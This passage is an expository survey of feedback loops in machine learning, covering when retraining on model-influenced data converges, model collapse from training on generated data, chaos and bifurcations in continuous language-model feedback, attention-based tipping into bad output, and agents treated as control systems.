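| 0.9 | 10 | 1, 1.9, 2.71 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.1 | −10 | 1, 2.1, 3.31 | 15.9 | 1,164 |
| −1.1 | 0.48 | 1, −0.1, 1.11 | −0.76 | −55 |

At ε = 0.5, retraining converges within a few rounds. At 0.9, it takes 22 rounds to reduce the deviation to a tenth. At 1.1, the deviation grows with each round. At −1.1, it also grows but switches direction each time, as when drivers crowd onto whichever road was last forecast to be empty. In reality, something outside this linear model, such as the length of a day, would limit the growth.

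The runs with ε = 0.9 and ε = 1.1 look similar for the first three rounds. Their training errors don't distinguish them either, because each new model fits the latest data as well as possible. You can tell them apart by comparing the changes between rounds. Each change is ε times the one before, so the changes shrink when ε is 0.9 and grow when it is 1.1.

### When retraining converges

The general theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond. If two models differ by a distance r, their data distributions differ by at most εr in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is the least rate at which the slope of the loss grows as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness β is the greatest rate at which that slope changes when a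 data point moves. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if

ε < γ/β,

repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, give a short proof. Take two deployed models, θ and φ. At G(φ), the average loss on φ's data has slope zero. Switching to θ's data moves the data by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slope at G(φ) becomes at most βε‖θ − φ‖. But on θ's data the best parameters are G(θ), so the slope at G(φ) must be at least γ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖. Therefore

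‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)·‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ < 1, retraining any two models brings them closer together, so repeated retraining converges to the same model regardless of the starting model. For the squared error in the example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes |ε| < 1.

The threshold is exact in that example but can be far stricter than necessary elsewhere. Perdomo and colleagues used records of 18,357 real borrowers to simulate a bank that retrains its credit-scoring model. A formula determined how applicants changed three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, in response to the score. Retraining converged in a few rounds when the response was weak but did not converge when it was strong. A slower version, which takes one gradient step per round, also converged for weak responses, although none of the tested values of ε met the theorem's convergence condition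 for this version.

A stable model is also not necessarily the best one. In another of their examples, a model predicts the flip of a biased coin, and the prediction strengthens the bias. The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε), but μ/(1 − 2ε) gives the lowest error after deployment. For μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, these are 0.14 and 0.25. The second model exaggerates the bias, which makes the coin easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

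### Thresholds and strong feedback

Many decisions depend on a threshold, so a small change in a model can cause a large change in the data used to retrain it. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 50%, treatment always works, and untreated patients always fall ill. If the model predicts a 100% risk for a group of identical patients, doctors treat them all and none fall ill. The retrained model then predicts a 0% risk, so doctors treat none of them and all fall ill. Retraining alternates between these two predictions forever, and no stable model exists.

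*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites empirical examples of such jumps in medicine, education and online search, and calls the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Even when the data respond continuously to the model, finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is well above 1, so researchers do not expect a fast general method.

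Their solution is to choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the pooled data. A stable mixture always exists for convex losses, even with thresholds. In the medical example, predicting 50% for half the patients and 49.9% for the rest is almost stable. Half the patients then receive treatment and half fall ill, so a mixture can be stable in this sense while chance decides who gets treated.

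The number of deployments needed grows roughly as d·ln(1/accuracy) for d parameters, whereas the method in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) needs a number that grows as a power of 1/accuracy. With ten parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, d·ln(1/accuracy) is about 46. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times per year.

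A simpler remedy is to penalize large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds δθ² to the squared error, which changes the example to

θ ← (μ + εθ)/(1 + δ).

With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.3, the multiplier falls to 0.85 and the prediction settles at 5 minutes instead of growing without bound. Visitors watch for 6.5 minutes on average, so this prediction is too low. But if every video has the same ε, the predictions are proportional to the videos' own appeal μ, so the platform still ranks them correctly.

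Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90% on display rank and 10% on quality, retraining eventually settles on quality. This result holds only if feedback is similar for all items. If one video has quality 1 and feedback 0.9, its prediction settles at 0.1·1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. A video with quality 0.6 and feedback 0.95 settles at 0.1·0.6/(1 − 0.95) = 1.2, so it ranks above the first video despite its lower quality.

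### Several models predicting the same outcome

When several investment funds forecast the same price and trade on their forecasts, each fund's data depend on all of their models. Piliouras and Yu (2022) analyze such a case in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. In their model, each firm predicts an outcome from several features, and the outcome moves against the firms' combined predictions. L is the sum of the firms' influences on the outcome.

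With two features, each firm puts a weight p on one feature and 1 − p on the other. In every round it multiplies each weight by e^(−η·g), where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If all firms start with the same model and use the same learning rate, they stay identical, and the whole market follows the map

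p → p/(p + (1 − p)·e^(u·(p − v))).

In the simulated example, the equilibrium v is 0.7, and u = 20η(1 + L) describes how strongly the firms react. The multiplier at the equilibrium is 1 − u·v·(1 − v), or 1 − 0.21u. It reaches −1 at u ≈ 9.5, where a period doubling occurs. The table gives the ranges that follow from the map, and its last row is Piliouras and Yu's simulation.

| Learning rate η, if L = 14 | Influence L, if η = 0.05 | Long-run behavior |
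|---|---|---|
| below 0.032 | below 8.5 | settles at 0.7 |
| 0.032 to 0.043 | 8.5 to 11.9 | alternates between two values |
| just above 0.043 | just above 11.9 | repeats every four rounds |
| 0.05 | 14 | chaos |

If each firm has an influence of 1 and η is 0.05, the market is stable with eight firms and starts to oscillate when the ninth enters. This loss of stability is soft, but the oscillation grows quickly as more firms enter. With 11 firms, p alternates between 0.46 and 0.94.

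Piliouras and Yu prove that small enough learning rates lead to the stable point under mild conditions, even with many features and different learning rates. They also prove that in the two-feature case, for any fixed learning rate, a large enough L causes Li–Yorke chaos: there is an uncountable set of starting states such that the runs from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. The theorem alone does not show that a typical run is irregular, but the simulation does, and the firms' losses also become irregular.

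A single firm with the same total influence follows the same map, so the result does not require competition. The simulation assumes that the outcome consists only of noise and the firms' own influence. Real funds use different models and update them at different times, which could raise or lower the threshold.

### What carries over to neural networks

The convergence theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is not the case for neural networks. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead measure the distance between models by their predictions, since people usually react to those and not to the weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions. However, this approach requires a stricter limit on how much the data can change when the model changes, based on relative changes in the probability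 of each kind of case.

With ε redefined in this way, retraining converges if

√(C·ε)·M/γ < 1,

where M is the steepest slope of the loss and C limits how much rarer a deployed model can make any kind of case. For networks that can only approximate the best prediction, the left side doubles, and the guarantee is convergence to the neighborhood of a stable model. The theorem also assumes that every retraining finds the best possible network, which ordinary training does not ensure.

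The experiment used a simulated credit task and a network with six hidden units. Rejected applicants replaced their changeable features with random ones and applied again. In this setting, the convergence guarantee for networks requires that every applicant, however good the application, be rejected with probability at least two thirds. Retraining converged at minimum rejection probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. But when almost everyone is rejected, the data hardly depend on the model, so the experiment tested weak feedback.

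### What an operator would have to measure

The easiest way to estimate the feedback is to compare successive models. In Hardt's linear model, the ratio of the changes over two rounds of retraining gives the multiplier. The method fails if the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In the watch-time example with ε = 0.9, if μ rises from 1 to 1.1 between the first two rounds, both changes equal 1 and the estimate is 1.0 instead of 0.9, which wrongly puts the loop at the edge of instability.

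An experiment can separate feedback from drift. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a small random number to each live prediction and measure how much of it reappears in the next prediction for the same item. Nothing else in the world depends on that random number, so any relationship must come from feedback. The standard error of the estimated slope is

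s/(σ·√n),

where s is the natural spread of the predictions, σ the spread of the added noise and n the number of items. With noise at 5% of the natural spread, 10,000 items give an error of 0.2, and a million give 0.02. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out the cost, which is that more noise improves the measurement but makes the published predictions worse.

Wager and colleagues ran a pilot on a predictive model in a working search engine. Their method keeps the model's weights fixed, so it measures how predictions feed back through the data, not how retraining changes the weights. To estimate ε in the watch-time example, one would measure how the added noise affects watch time itself. The convergence, oscillation and chaos described above come from theory and simulation, not measurements on deployed recommendation, pricing or trading systems.

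Adding independent noise to each forecast can also fail to reveal collective effects. If a navigation service randomly raises some drivers' forecasts and lowers others', the total traffic on a road may hardly change, even though raising all forecasts together would empty it. To measure this effect, the service would have to vary its forecasts for whole cities or whole days, which leaves far fewer independent observations.

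To apply the theorem, an operator would deploy different models to comparable groups, measure the distance between the resulting data distributions and divide it by the distance between the models' parameters. The largest ratio found is only a lower bound on ε, because ε must bound the ratio for every pair of models. Estimating distances between distributions also takes a lot of data. In Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples, halving the tolerated error multiplies the required data by 2^m for m variables, or about 2,000 for the credit data, which has ten features and one outcome.

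An operator may first want to know whether the model's predictions are influencing its data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing some predictions with a fixed checkerboard pattern that assigns labels by region and swaps them at regular intervals. If cases become more or less common where the pattern assigns a particular label, the predictions are influencing the data. In tests on artificial data streams and on real datasets with added feedback, detection improved with longer intervals. When there was no feedback, the method falsely reported it in 0 to 20% of runs, compared with a nominal rate of 1%. The method also gives some cases arbitrary predictions, which would be hard to justify in lending or medicine.

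### Training on a model's own outputs

A generative model influences its data most directly when its outputs become training data for the next model. Self-rewarded training is a related loop in which majority votes replace known answers. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can build up over repeated rounds of such training.

The mean example shows why it matters whether new data replace the old or join them. Suppose the first model estimates an average from n real examples and each later model learns from n examples generated by its predecessor. If each round replaces the data, then

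θ ← θ + e,

where e is a fresh sampling error. The multiplier is exactly 1, so no error ever dies out, and the errors add up to a random walk. If 10% of each training set is fresh real data, the multiplier is 0.9 and old errors fade. If the generated data join a growing pool instead, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the pool, so its error counts only 1/k as much.

The table shows each model's typical error as a multiple of the first model's error, assuming the spread of the data stays constant.

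| Training data | Model 1 | Model 10 | Model 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by generated data | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Replaced, with 10% fresh real data | 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Accumulated, no fresh data | 1 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

If the models also estimate the spread, replacing the data usually shrinks it. With the standard variance formula that divides by n, the expected variance falls by a fraction 1/n per round. For n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, and rare cases disappear first.

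*Context Collapse* (2026) proves the same contrast for linear regression. The error almost surely diverges when each round replaces the data, while accumulating data almost surely averts collapse. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation works only under regularity conditions.

Accumulating data also preserves old errors. Hardt calculates how fast an error in the initial model fades if every round adds real and generated data in fixed proportions. With 10% real data and no sampling error, the initial error falls as t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. If each round instead replaces the old data with a new mixture containing 10% real data, the error halves about every seven rounds. A developer therefore has to choose between limiting new sampling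 errors and correcting old ones quickly.

The initial error can disappear even if the share of fresh data shrinks toward zero. In Hardt's model without accumulation, this happens exactly when the fresh shares sum to infinity over all rounds or one round uses only fresh data. If the share in round t is 1/t, starting from t = 2, 1/T of the initial error remains after round T. If the share is 1/t², half of the initial error never disappears. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026) derives an explicit condition of this kind for accumulated data, covering the mean and spread of a normal distribution.

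These results understate the difficulty of training in each round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up, all of which Hardt's calculation leaves out: limited samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies the type of model behind many image generators, the generated distribution kept spreading out over successive rounds with 10% fresh data. A multiplier of 0.9 keeps the total error bounded only if the error added in each round is bounded, and a poorly fitted model can add more every round.

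## Does bifurcation theory predict anything about language models?

A language model takes its own output as input even when nobody retrains it. It writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it scores every possible next token, and the scores determine the tokens' probabilities. The surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

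A language model generating text forms a closed loop, but its state, the text so far, is hard to analyze with bifurcation theory because it changes in whole tokens and gets longer at every step. The most precise predictions so far are for a modified loop whose state is a fixed-length list of numbers. Predictions about ordinary text are much less precise.

### The soft-token loop

A language model represents every token by a vector, its embedding. Instead of picking one token, a program can feed back the average of all embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A reasoning method called Soft Thinking works this way. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, analyzes the resulting map,

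F(x) = Σ pₜ(x)·eₜ,

where x is the vector fed back last, eₜ is the embedding of token t and pₜ is its probability. The probabilities are proportional to e^(zₜ/T), where zₜ is the token's score and T is the sampling temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the token with the highest score.

This is a map with a fixed number of variables because the prompt never changes and the only input after it is the latest average vector. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model that Jones studied most closely, the state is 896 numbers.

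The derivative of the map, which determines how small deviations grow, is

DF = (1/T)·Σₚ·J.

J is the derivative of the whole network, from the input vector to its final internal state. Σₚ is the covariance of the embeddings under the next-token probabilities, so it is large when several tokens with different embeddings compete. (This form applies if the model uses the same embeddings for reading and for scoring. Otherwise Σₚ involves both sets.)

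A model with two tokens shows what the factors do. Let their embeddings be 1 and −1 and let the network turn x into h(x). The scores are then h(x) and −h(x), and the map becomes

F(x) = tanh(h(x)/T).

Its derivative is (1/T)·(1 − F²)·h′(x), where 1 − F² is the variance of the embeddings. If the network returns its input unchanged, so that h(x) = x, the balanced state at zero is stable above T = 1. The loop goes through a pitchfork bifurcation at T = 1, and below that it settles close to one of the tokens. The derivative at that settled state is 0.17 at T = 0.5 and 0.005 at T = 0.25, because the variance shrinks faster than 1/T grows. If the network reverses the sign, so that h(x) = −x, the loop goes through a period doubling at T = 1 instead, and below that it alternates between the tokens.

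For real models, Jones proves that above a certain temperature, the loop reaches the same equilibrium from every starting state. For Qwen2.5-0.5B that temperature is at least 2,700, but runs without other interventions were chaotic only up to about 1.9, so the bound is too loose to locate the chaos. Jones also proves that in models with shared embeddings, cycles and chaos require the network, because without it a kind of energy falls at every step.

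### Between repeating text and chaos

Jones varied both the temperature and a steering strength α, the size of a fixed vector added to the network's internal state, as a fraction of that state's typical size. One scan covered 512 × 512 combinations of temperature and α, with α between 6.25% and 7.75%. In 30% of them, the loop was chaotic over 300 steps, meaning it had a positive Lyapunov exponent and no detected period. In a random sample of these chaotic cases, 74% did not settle into a cycle within 100,000 steps.

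The text repeats in some windows among the chaotic settings. In one window, the most probable tokens spell "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph. With the same temperature and steering but a different starting vector, the loop repeats "is it" forever, so this window has two attractors with separate basins.

The scans included models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Without steering, changing the temperature produced chaos with repeating windows in 11 of 14 models. With steering, 21% of the settings in one scan of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, while Qwen2.5-72B was chaotic only in a narrow band. Size is a poor guide to how often a model is chaotic, because across eight prompts the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was chaotic at 9 to 17 of 48 temperatures and the 7-billion-parameter one at 0 to 7.

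The meaning of the steering vector hardly matters either. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a vector derived from philosophical sentences made 6.8% of the settings in one scan chaotic, and three random vectors of the same length each made 7.6% to 12.5% chaotic. Most of the extra growth from the philosophical vector came from Σₚ/T, the factor that describes competition between tokens.

A loop can be chaotic even when its visible text repeats. Along one line of settings, 182 loops were chaotic, and in 65 of these the most probable tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while their probabilities kept changing irregularly. Someone monitoring only the text would have classified these 65 loops as periodic.

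### Forecasts from the model's own derivatives

The "is it" cycle disappears in a fold when α reaches about 0.0628. Just beyond the fold the loop still lingers where the cycle used to be. Let u be the deviation along the slowest direction and ε the distance of α from the fold. One round of the old cycle then changes u approximately by

u → u + a·ε + b·u²,

where a and b come from the network's first and second derivatives at the fold. Close to u = 0 each round changes the state very little. The number of rounds needed to cross the region where |b·u| is below 0.1 is about

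n = (2/κ)·arctan(0.1/κ), with κ = √(a·b·ε).

For this fold, a·b is 123. At ε = 0.00001 the formula gives 70.4 rounds, and the network took 71. At ε = 0.000003 it gives 143.8, and the network took 144. No number in the formula was fitted to the measured times, although Jones had developed the method on this fold.

The stronger test used four other folds, with every forecast fixed before the test runs. The arctangent formula was within one round of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases. This total is slightly flattering, because both stages of the test narrowly failed their preset criteria. In the first stage, the main forecast iterated the map above step by step and succeeded in 23 of 24 cases, but the criterion required all 24. The formula, then a secondary forecast, got all 24 right. Jones made it the main forecast for the second stage, where it got 18 of 24. All six of its misses were at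 one fold, which the loop passed 3% to 5% faster than predicted.

Such a forecast predicts how long the old pattern lasts after a setting passes its critical value. It requires the model's weights, an exactly repeatable loop and a fold whose location is already known.

The spacing of period doublings also fits the theory. In many maps with repeated period doublings, the parameter distance between successive doublings shrinks by a factor that approaches 4.6692. Jones followed nine doublings of the "The existence" cycle, and the last measured factor was 4.6688. The motion there is apparently close to one-dimensional, despite the 896 variables.

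Lyapunov exponents also predict how much two copies of the loop must read of each other's output to stay together. Suppose each copy receives a share c of the other's vector and 1 − c of its own. A small difference between them then grows on average by a factor of e^λ·(1 − 2c) per step, where λ is the exponent of a single loop, so the copies should stay together if c exceeds (1 − e^(−λ))/2. The measured growth rates roughly agreed with the predicted ones. For the least chaotic of three test loops, the predicted threshold was 0.046, and nearby copies began to synchronize at a c between 0.045 and 0.05. Another pair had a predicted threshold of 0.089 but needed at least 0.12, because the copies occasionally drifted apart in bursts.

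Jones used interval arithmetic, as Cyranka and colleagues did for their cart-pole controller, to prove that the full network has a stable eight-step cycle. A second proof shows that, at other settings, a two-step and a three-step cycle are both stable, so two repeating texts coexist. The certified regions are extremely small, with a radius of about 10⁻²⁰⁵ around the two-step cycle, so the proof does not establish which cycle a practical starting vector leads to. The evidence for chaos is only numerical.

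### When rounding errors change the text

A graphics processor handles several requests together in a batch. The batch layout can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Jones ran each of 384 loops of Qwen2.5-0.5B twice from the same start, changing only the batch layout. The text differed between the two runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones. When the layout stayed the same, repeated runs were identical to the last bit.

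These runs used 64-bit numbers. With a 16-bit format, almost all pairs, including the periodic ones, separated within two steps. The type of attractor therefore predicts whether a run is reproducible at high numerical precision but not at low precision.

The effect can change a model's answers, but mainly where the method already works poorly. When Qwen2.5-7B used Soft Thinking on 256 school mathematics problems, a different batch layout changed 21% of its answers. This fell to 6% when both runs received the same recorded vectors, so most of the changes came from feedback. But the model solved at most 30% of the problems with Soft Thinking, compared with 89% with ordinary step-by-step generation. Three reasoning models did much better with Soft Thinking, and nearly all their changed answers were on problems where they had run out of steps. On problems they finished within the step limit,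 the layout changed only 3 of 480 answers.

Ordinary generation differs from the soft-token loop because the text grows and the program feeds back single tokens. Jones does not claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in this sense, and a search for a connection between the two found none. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate for prompts whose soft-token loop was chaotic, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for problem difficulty.

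The short window does not seem to cause the chaos. When Qwen2.5-7B received its last 8 or 16 average vectors as input, it was chaotic at more than four fifths of the tested temperatures, compared with a third when it received only one. Randomness affects the forecasts more. When the program averaged eight randomly drawn tokens instead of using the exact average, the loop stayed near the vanished cycle for about 8 steps instead of 120, so a timing forecast based on the exact map would be far off.

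### A formula for tipping within an answer

Johnson and Huo (2025), physicists at George Washington University, studied ordinary token-by-token output in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*. They examined when an answer switches from good to bad content even though the program always picks the most probable token, and derived a formula for a single attention head, the component that determines how much each earlier token counts.

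Let the vectors A, B and D stand for the prompt, good content and bad content. A dot product such as A·B measures how strongly two vectors align, and it also grows with their lengths. After n outputs of type B, the latest input is B, so the head gives the prompt a weight of e^(A·B) and each earlier B a weight of e^(B·B). The weighted sum is

c = e^(A·B)·A + n·e^(B·B)·B.

The next output is the one whose vector has the larger dot product with c. Setting c·D equal to c·B and solving for n gives

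n* = [A·(B − D)·e^(A·B)] / [B·(D − B)·e^(B·B)],

rounded up to the next whole number. The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favors good content, and the denominator how strongly each good output favors bad content next. If both are positive, the output tips after n* good tokens.

Johnson and Huo (2025) give an example in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The dot products are A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710. The formula gives 2.65, so the head produces three good outputs before the first bad one. Equivalently, the head switches to bad outputs when the prompt's share of the attention falls below 21%.

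| Good outputs so far | Prompt's share of the attention | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | good |
| 1 | 41% | good |
| 2 | 26% | good |
| 3 | 19% | bad |

Delayed tipping requires B·D to be larger than B·B, which is possible only if D is longer than B. If all vectors had the same length, good output would continue forever. As B·D falls toward B·B, n* grows without limit, and below that point tipping no longer occurs. A small change in the vectors can therefore change the long-run output completely, as in a bifurcation. When tipping does occur, the good output is a long transient rather than an attractor.

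The formula also predicts that polite phrases do not affect n* if their vectors are at right angles to both B and D, because they then add nothing to either side of the comparison. Repeating the prompt's substantive content doubles the numerator. In the example, this raises 2.65 to 5.3, so the output tips after six good tokens instead of three.

### Tests on trained models

The first paper only compared the formula with a numerical simulation of the same head, where the two must agree. The second added an example from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In 2026 the group tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters on three prompts and a control. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) represented good and bad content by averaging the network's internal vectors over six good phrases and six bad ones.

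The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed for 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, excluding two close to the boundary. With those two included, it was right for 16 of 18, but always answering "immediate" would have been right for 13. Even if the 18 cases were independent, a guesser with a 13-in-18 chance of being right each time would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time, and the cases are not independent because the same prompts and phrases recur. The test also provides little evidence about whether the formula gives the right number of good outputs, because few cases had a delay to predict.

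Off-topic and garbled sentences also counted as "bad". Small models often produce such sentences, which may explain why so many cases tipped immediately. Negation caused errors too. The sentence "The Earth is not flat" is true, but its internal vectors resemble those of the false claim that the Earth is flat.

*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extended the derivation to many layers. In its simplified model, each layer passes on some of the prompt's content, which delays the tipping. A rule based on this theory correctly separated immediate from delayed tipping in 19 of 21 cases, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. The prediction uses the network's internal vectors after the first generated token. The main test also measures tipping from internal vectors, so the prediction and the measured outcome are not independent.

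The many-layer formula leaves out the learned matrices inside each head, the positions of tokens, the rescaling of vectors between layers and the layers of ordinary neurons. Huo and Johnson acknowledge "massive over-simplifications" in the one-head version. They also removed the rescaling and the ordinary neurons from GPT-2, and its output still tipped into repetition. Attention can therefore cause tipping on its own, but the experiment does not show how often it causes tipping in a complete model. Jones notes that previous dynamical studies of generated text, including another by Huo and Johnson's group, did not compute the cycles, multipliers or bifurcations of the language model's own map.

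The largest gap is between the tested models and current chatbots. GPT-2 and the others did not go through the later training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and Johnson and Huo accept that such training may delay or suppress tipping. As evidence on a larger system, they cite a Center for Countering Digital Hate report in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts were harmful. This result is consistent with the theory but does not test the formula, because ChatGPT's internal vectors are not public. They also propose the formula as a low-compute warning monitor for models on phones, but its false-alarm rate on realistic conversations would first need to be measured. Johnson discloses co-founding a company that advises on AI deployment.

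### How long does inserted text have an effect?

One can also treat a text-writing loop as a black box, disturb it and see whether it returns to its earlier behavior. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model its own output for 30 steps, added outside text at one step and grouped similar outputs. Most experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

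Two runs with the same prompt and no inserted text ended in different groups about 35% of the time, because the program picks tokens at random. With up to 400 tokens of inserted text, this share rose to at most 67%. The inserted text therefore accounts for about 32 of those 67 percentage points, or less than half.

Whether a change lasts depends on how much history the loop keeps. Kaplanski counted how often a run left its original group and was still outside it at the end. The stricter measure counted only runs that stayed in the group they entered right after the insertion.

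| History kept | Inserted text | Still outside the original group | Still in the new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 tokens | 36% | 16% |
| Everything | 1,500 tokens | 75–80% | 51% |

The two rows use different amounts of text, but 400 tokens were already enough to keep about half of the full-history runs outside their original group. The shorter history holds roughly 20 replies of 600 characters, so the inserted text usually drops out before the last step. The loop then seems to recover partly because that text is no longer in the model's input. The stored history is part of the system's state, so changing the memory rule changes the dynamical system.

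In another version of the loop, each output replaces all earlier text. Nearly every run switched groups after an insertion, but only because the inserted text became the new state, so this result doesn't show how hard it is to push a run from one group to another. When the model could read the inserted text once without storing it, 12% to 32% of the runs switched.

The 30-step limit caused one misleading result. With the full history, the share of runs that remained in the new group fell from 51% to 32% when the inserted text grew from 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, as if longer text had a weaker effect. Kaplanski found that after another 50 steps the dip had shrunk by 73% and could be due to chance.

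### Is "attractor" more than an analogy?

The word "attractor" has its exact meaning in the soft-token loop, which is a fixed map with some attracting cycles that have been proved. It also has its exact meaning in certain networks that pass an internal state through the same layers repeatedly before choosing a token. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that this state converges to an equilibrium for the vast majority of tokens. The paper introduces a model that solves for such an equilibrium directly. With 770 million parameters, the model outperformed a standard model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text. The attractors in these networks exist within the calculation for a single token, so they do not determine the course of a conversation.

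Text loops can also have true cycles. Jones cites a 2025 paper by Wang, Li and colleagues on "attractor cycles" in successive paraphrasing, where a model repeatedly rewrites its own latest version. If each version is fully determined by the previous one and has a limited length, the sequence must eventually cycle, because there are only finitely many possible texts. The existence of a cycle is therefore expected, but it would be informative if the cycles were short and many different starting sentences led to the same few.

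A conversation that keeps its whole history can never return to an earlier state, since the text only gets longer. Only a summary of the conversation, such as its topic or tone, can settle. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared the tone early and late in long conversations with six models. The score for neutral tone rose from 0.66 to 0.79 in Grok 4.1 but fell from 0.41 to 0.23 in Gemini Flash Lite. Drift toward a typical tone would be expected near an attractor, but a slow trend with no end point would look the same. Telling them apart requires starting conversations with different tones to check that they converge, then disturbing them to check that they return.

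Even a sharp transition may come from the experiment rather than the language model. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) examined a test that feeds models their own output and measures whether a small difference between two copies survives. The difference died out at low temperatures and survived above a critical temperature between 0.434 and 0.439. The change had the mathematical signature of a known type of phase transition.

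However, the result did not depend on the model across 19 models spanning a 70-fold range of sizes, whereas adding a single start-of-text token changed it markedly. A version of the test in which the copies could not lock into a fixed state showed no transition. Vera Zúñiga concludes that the transition comes from how the test was built. Any claimed attractor can be checked the same way, by changing the model and the loop separately. The chaos in the soft-token loop does depend on the model, since two Qwen models differed clearly in the same loop with the same prompts.

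### Agents as control systems

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, with software that stores its memory and runs tools such as a web browser. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes this as a closed loop whose state is the text the model can see plus any lasting memory. The paper treats stability as a property of the software rather than the model, which fits the effect of memory in Kaplanski's loops. It calls an agent stable if its expected progress toward the goal never falls. Expected progress then resembles a Lyapunov function with its sign reversed, but the condition holds only on average, and progress on a task such as repairing a program has no formula that a verifier could check.

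*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) surveys systems in which a language model sends commands to a machine or a network of machines, and treats the model's errors as an outside disturbance. If the errors have a known limit, standard theory can bound how far the machine strays, as it did for bounded pushes on the tanh loop, but a language model's errors have no natural limit. One remedy in the survey is a safety filter, which changes any command that would take the machine out of a set of safe states. The guarantee then depends on the filter and a model of the machine rather than on the language model.

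Other proposals concern the language model's internal state. *When control meets large language models* (2026) reviews work that treats this state like that of a machine and studies which states an input can reach, which states one can infer from the output, and whether the state's motion is stable.

An agent can also change the controller while the machine is running. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, distinguish five levels of authority:

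| Level | What the agent can change during operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing, because the control rule is fixed |
| 2 | its memory and the controller's parameters |
| 3 | which controller or tool is active |
| 4 | how the components are connected |
| 5 | the goal |

Each level includes the capabilities of the levels below it. Level 2 contains adaptive controllers such as the MH-96. Control theory has conditions that guarantee stability under each kind of change alone, such as parameters changing slowly or switches being rare. Eslami and Yu argue that the danger comes from combining different kinds of change.

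Switching between controllers can destabilize a loop even if each controller is stable on its own, so testing them separately would miss the problem. Suppose one controller produces the map x → 0.5x + 2y, y → 0.5y, and another produces x → 0.5x, y → 2x + 0.5y. Both maps have multipliers of 0.5, so either controller alone would bring the machine to rest. If an agent alternates between them at every step, however, deviations grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. The deviations die out if the agent keeps each controller for five steps before switching.

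The framework makes such interactions explicit, but applying it requires equations for how the agent decides when to switch. For a language model, the only such equations are those of the whole network. Eslami and Yu also set the ambiguity of language to zero and leave it for later work, so they do not address this hazard, which is specific to agents that take instructions in words.

Researchers have at least measured how the order of agents in a group affects their decisions. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents with different roles judge 5,760 invented credit applications in turn, using all 24 possible orders of the agents. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the order. With larger models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later agents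 almost never corrected an earlier mistake. The size of the order effect in large models is uncertain because the paper gives it as 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another.

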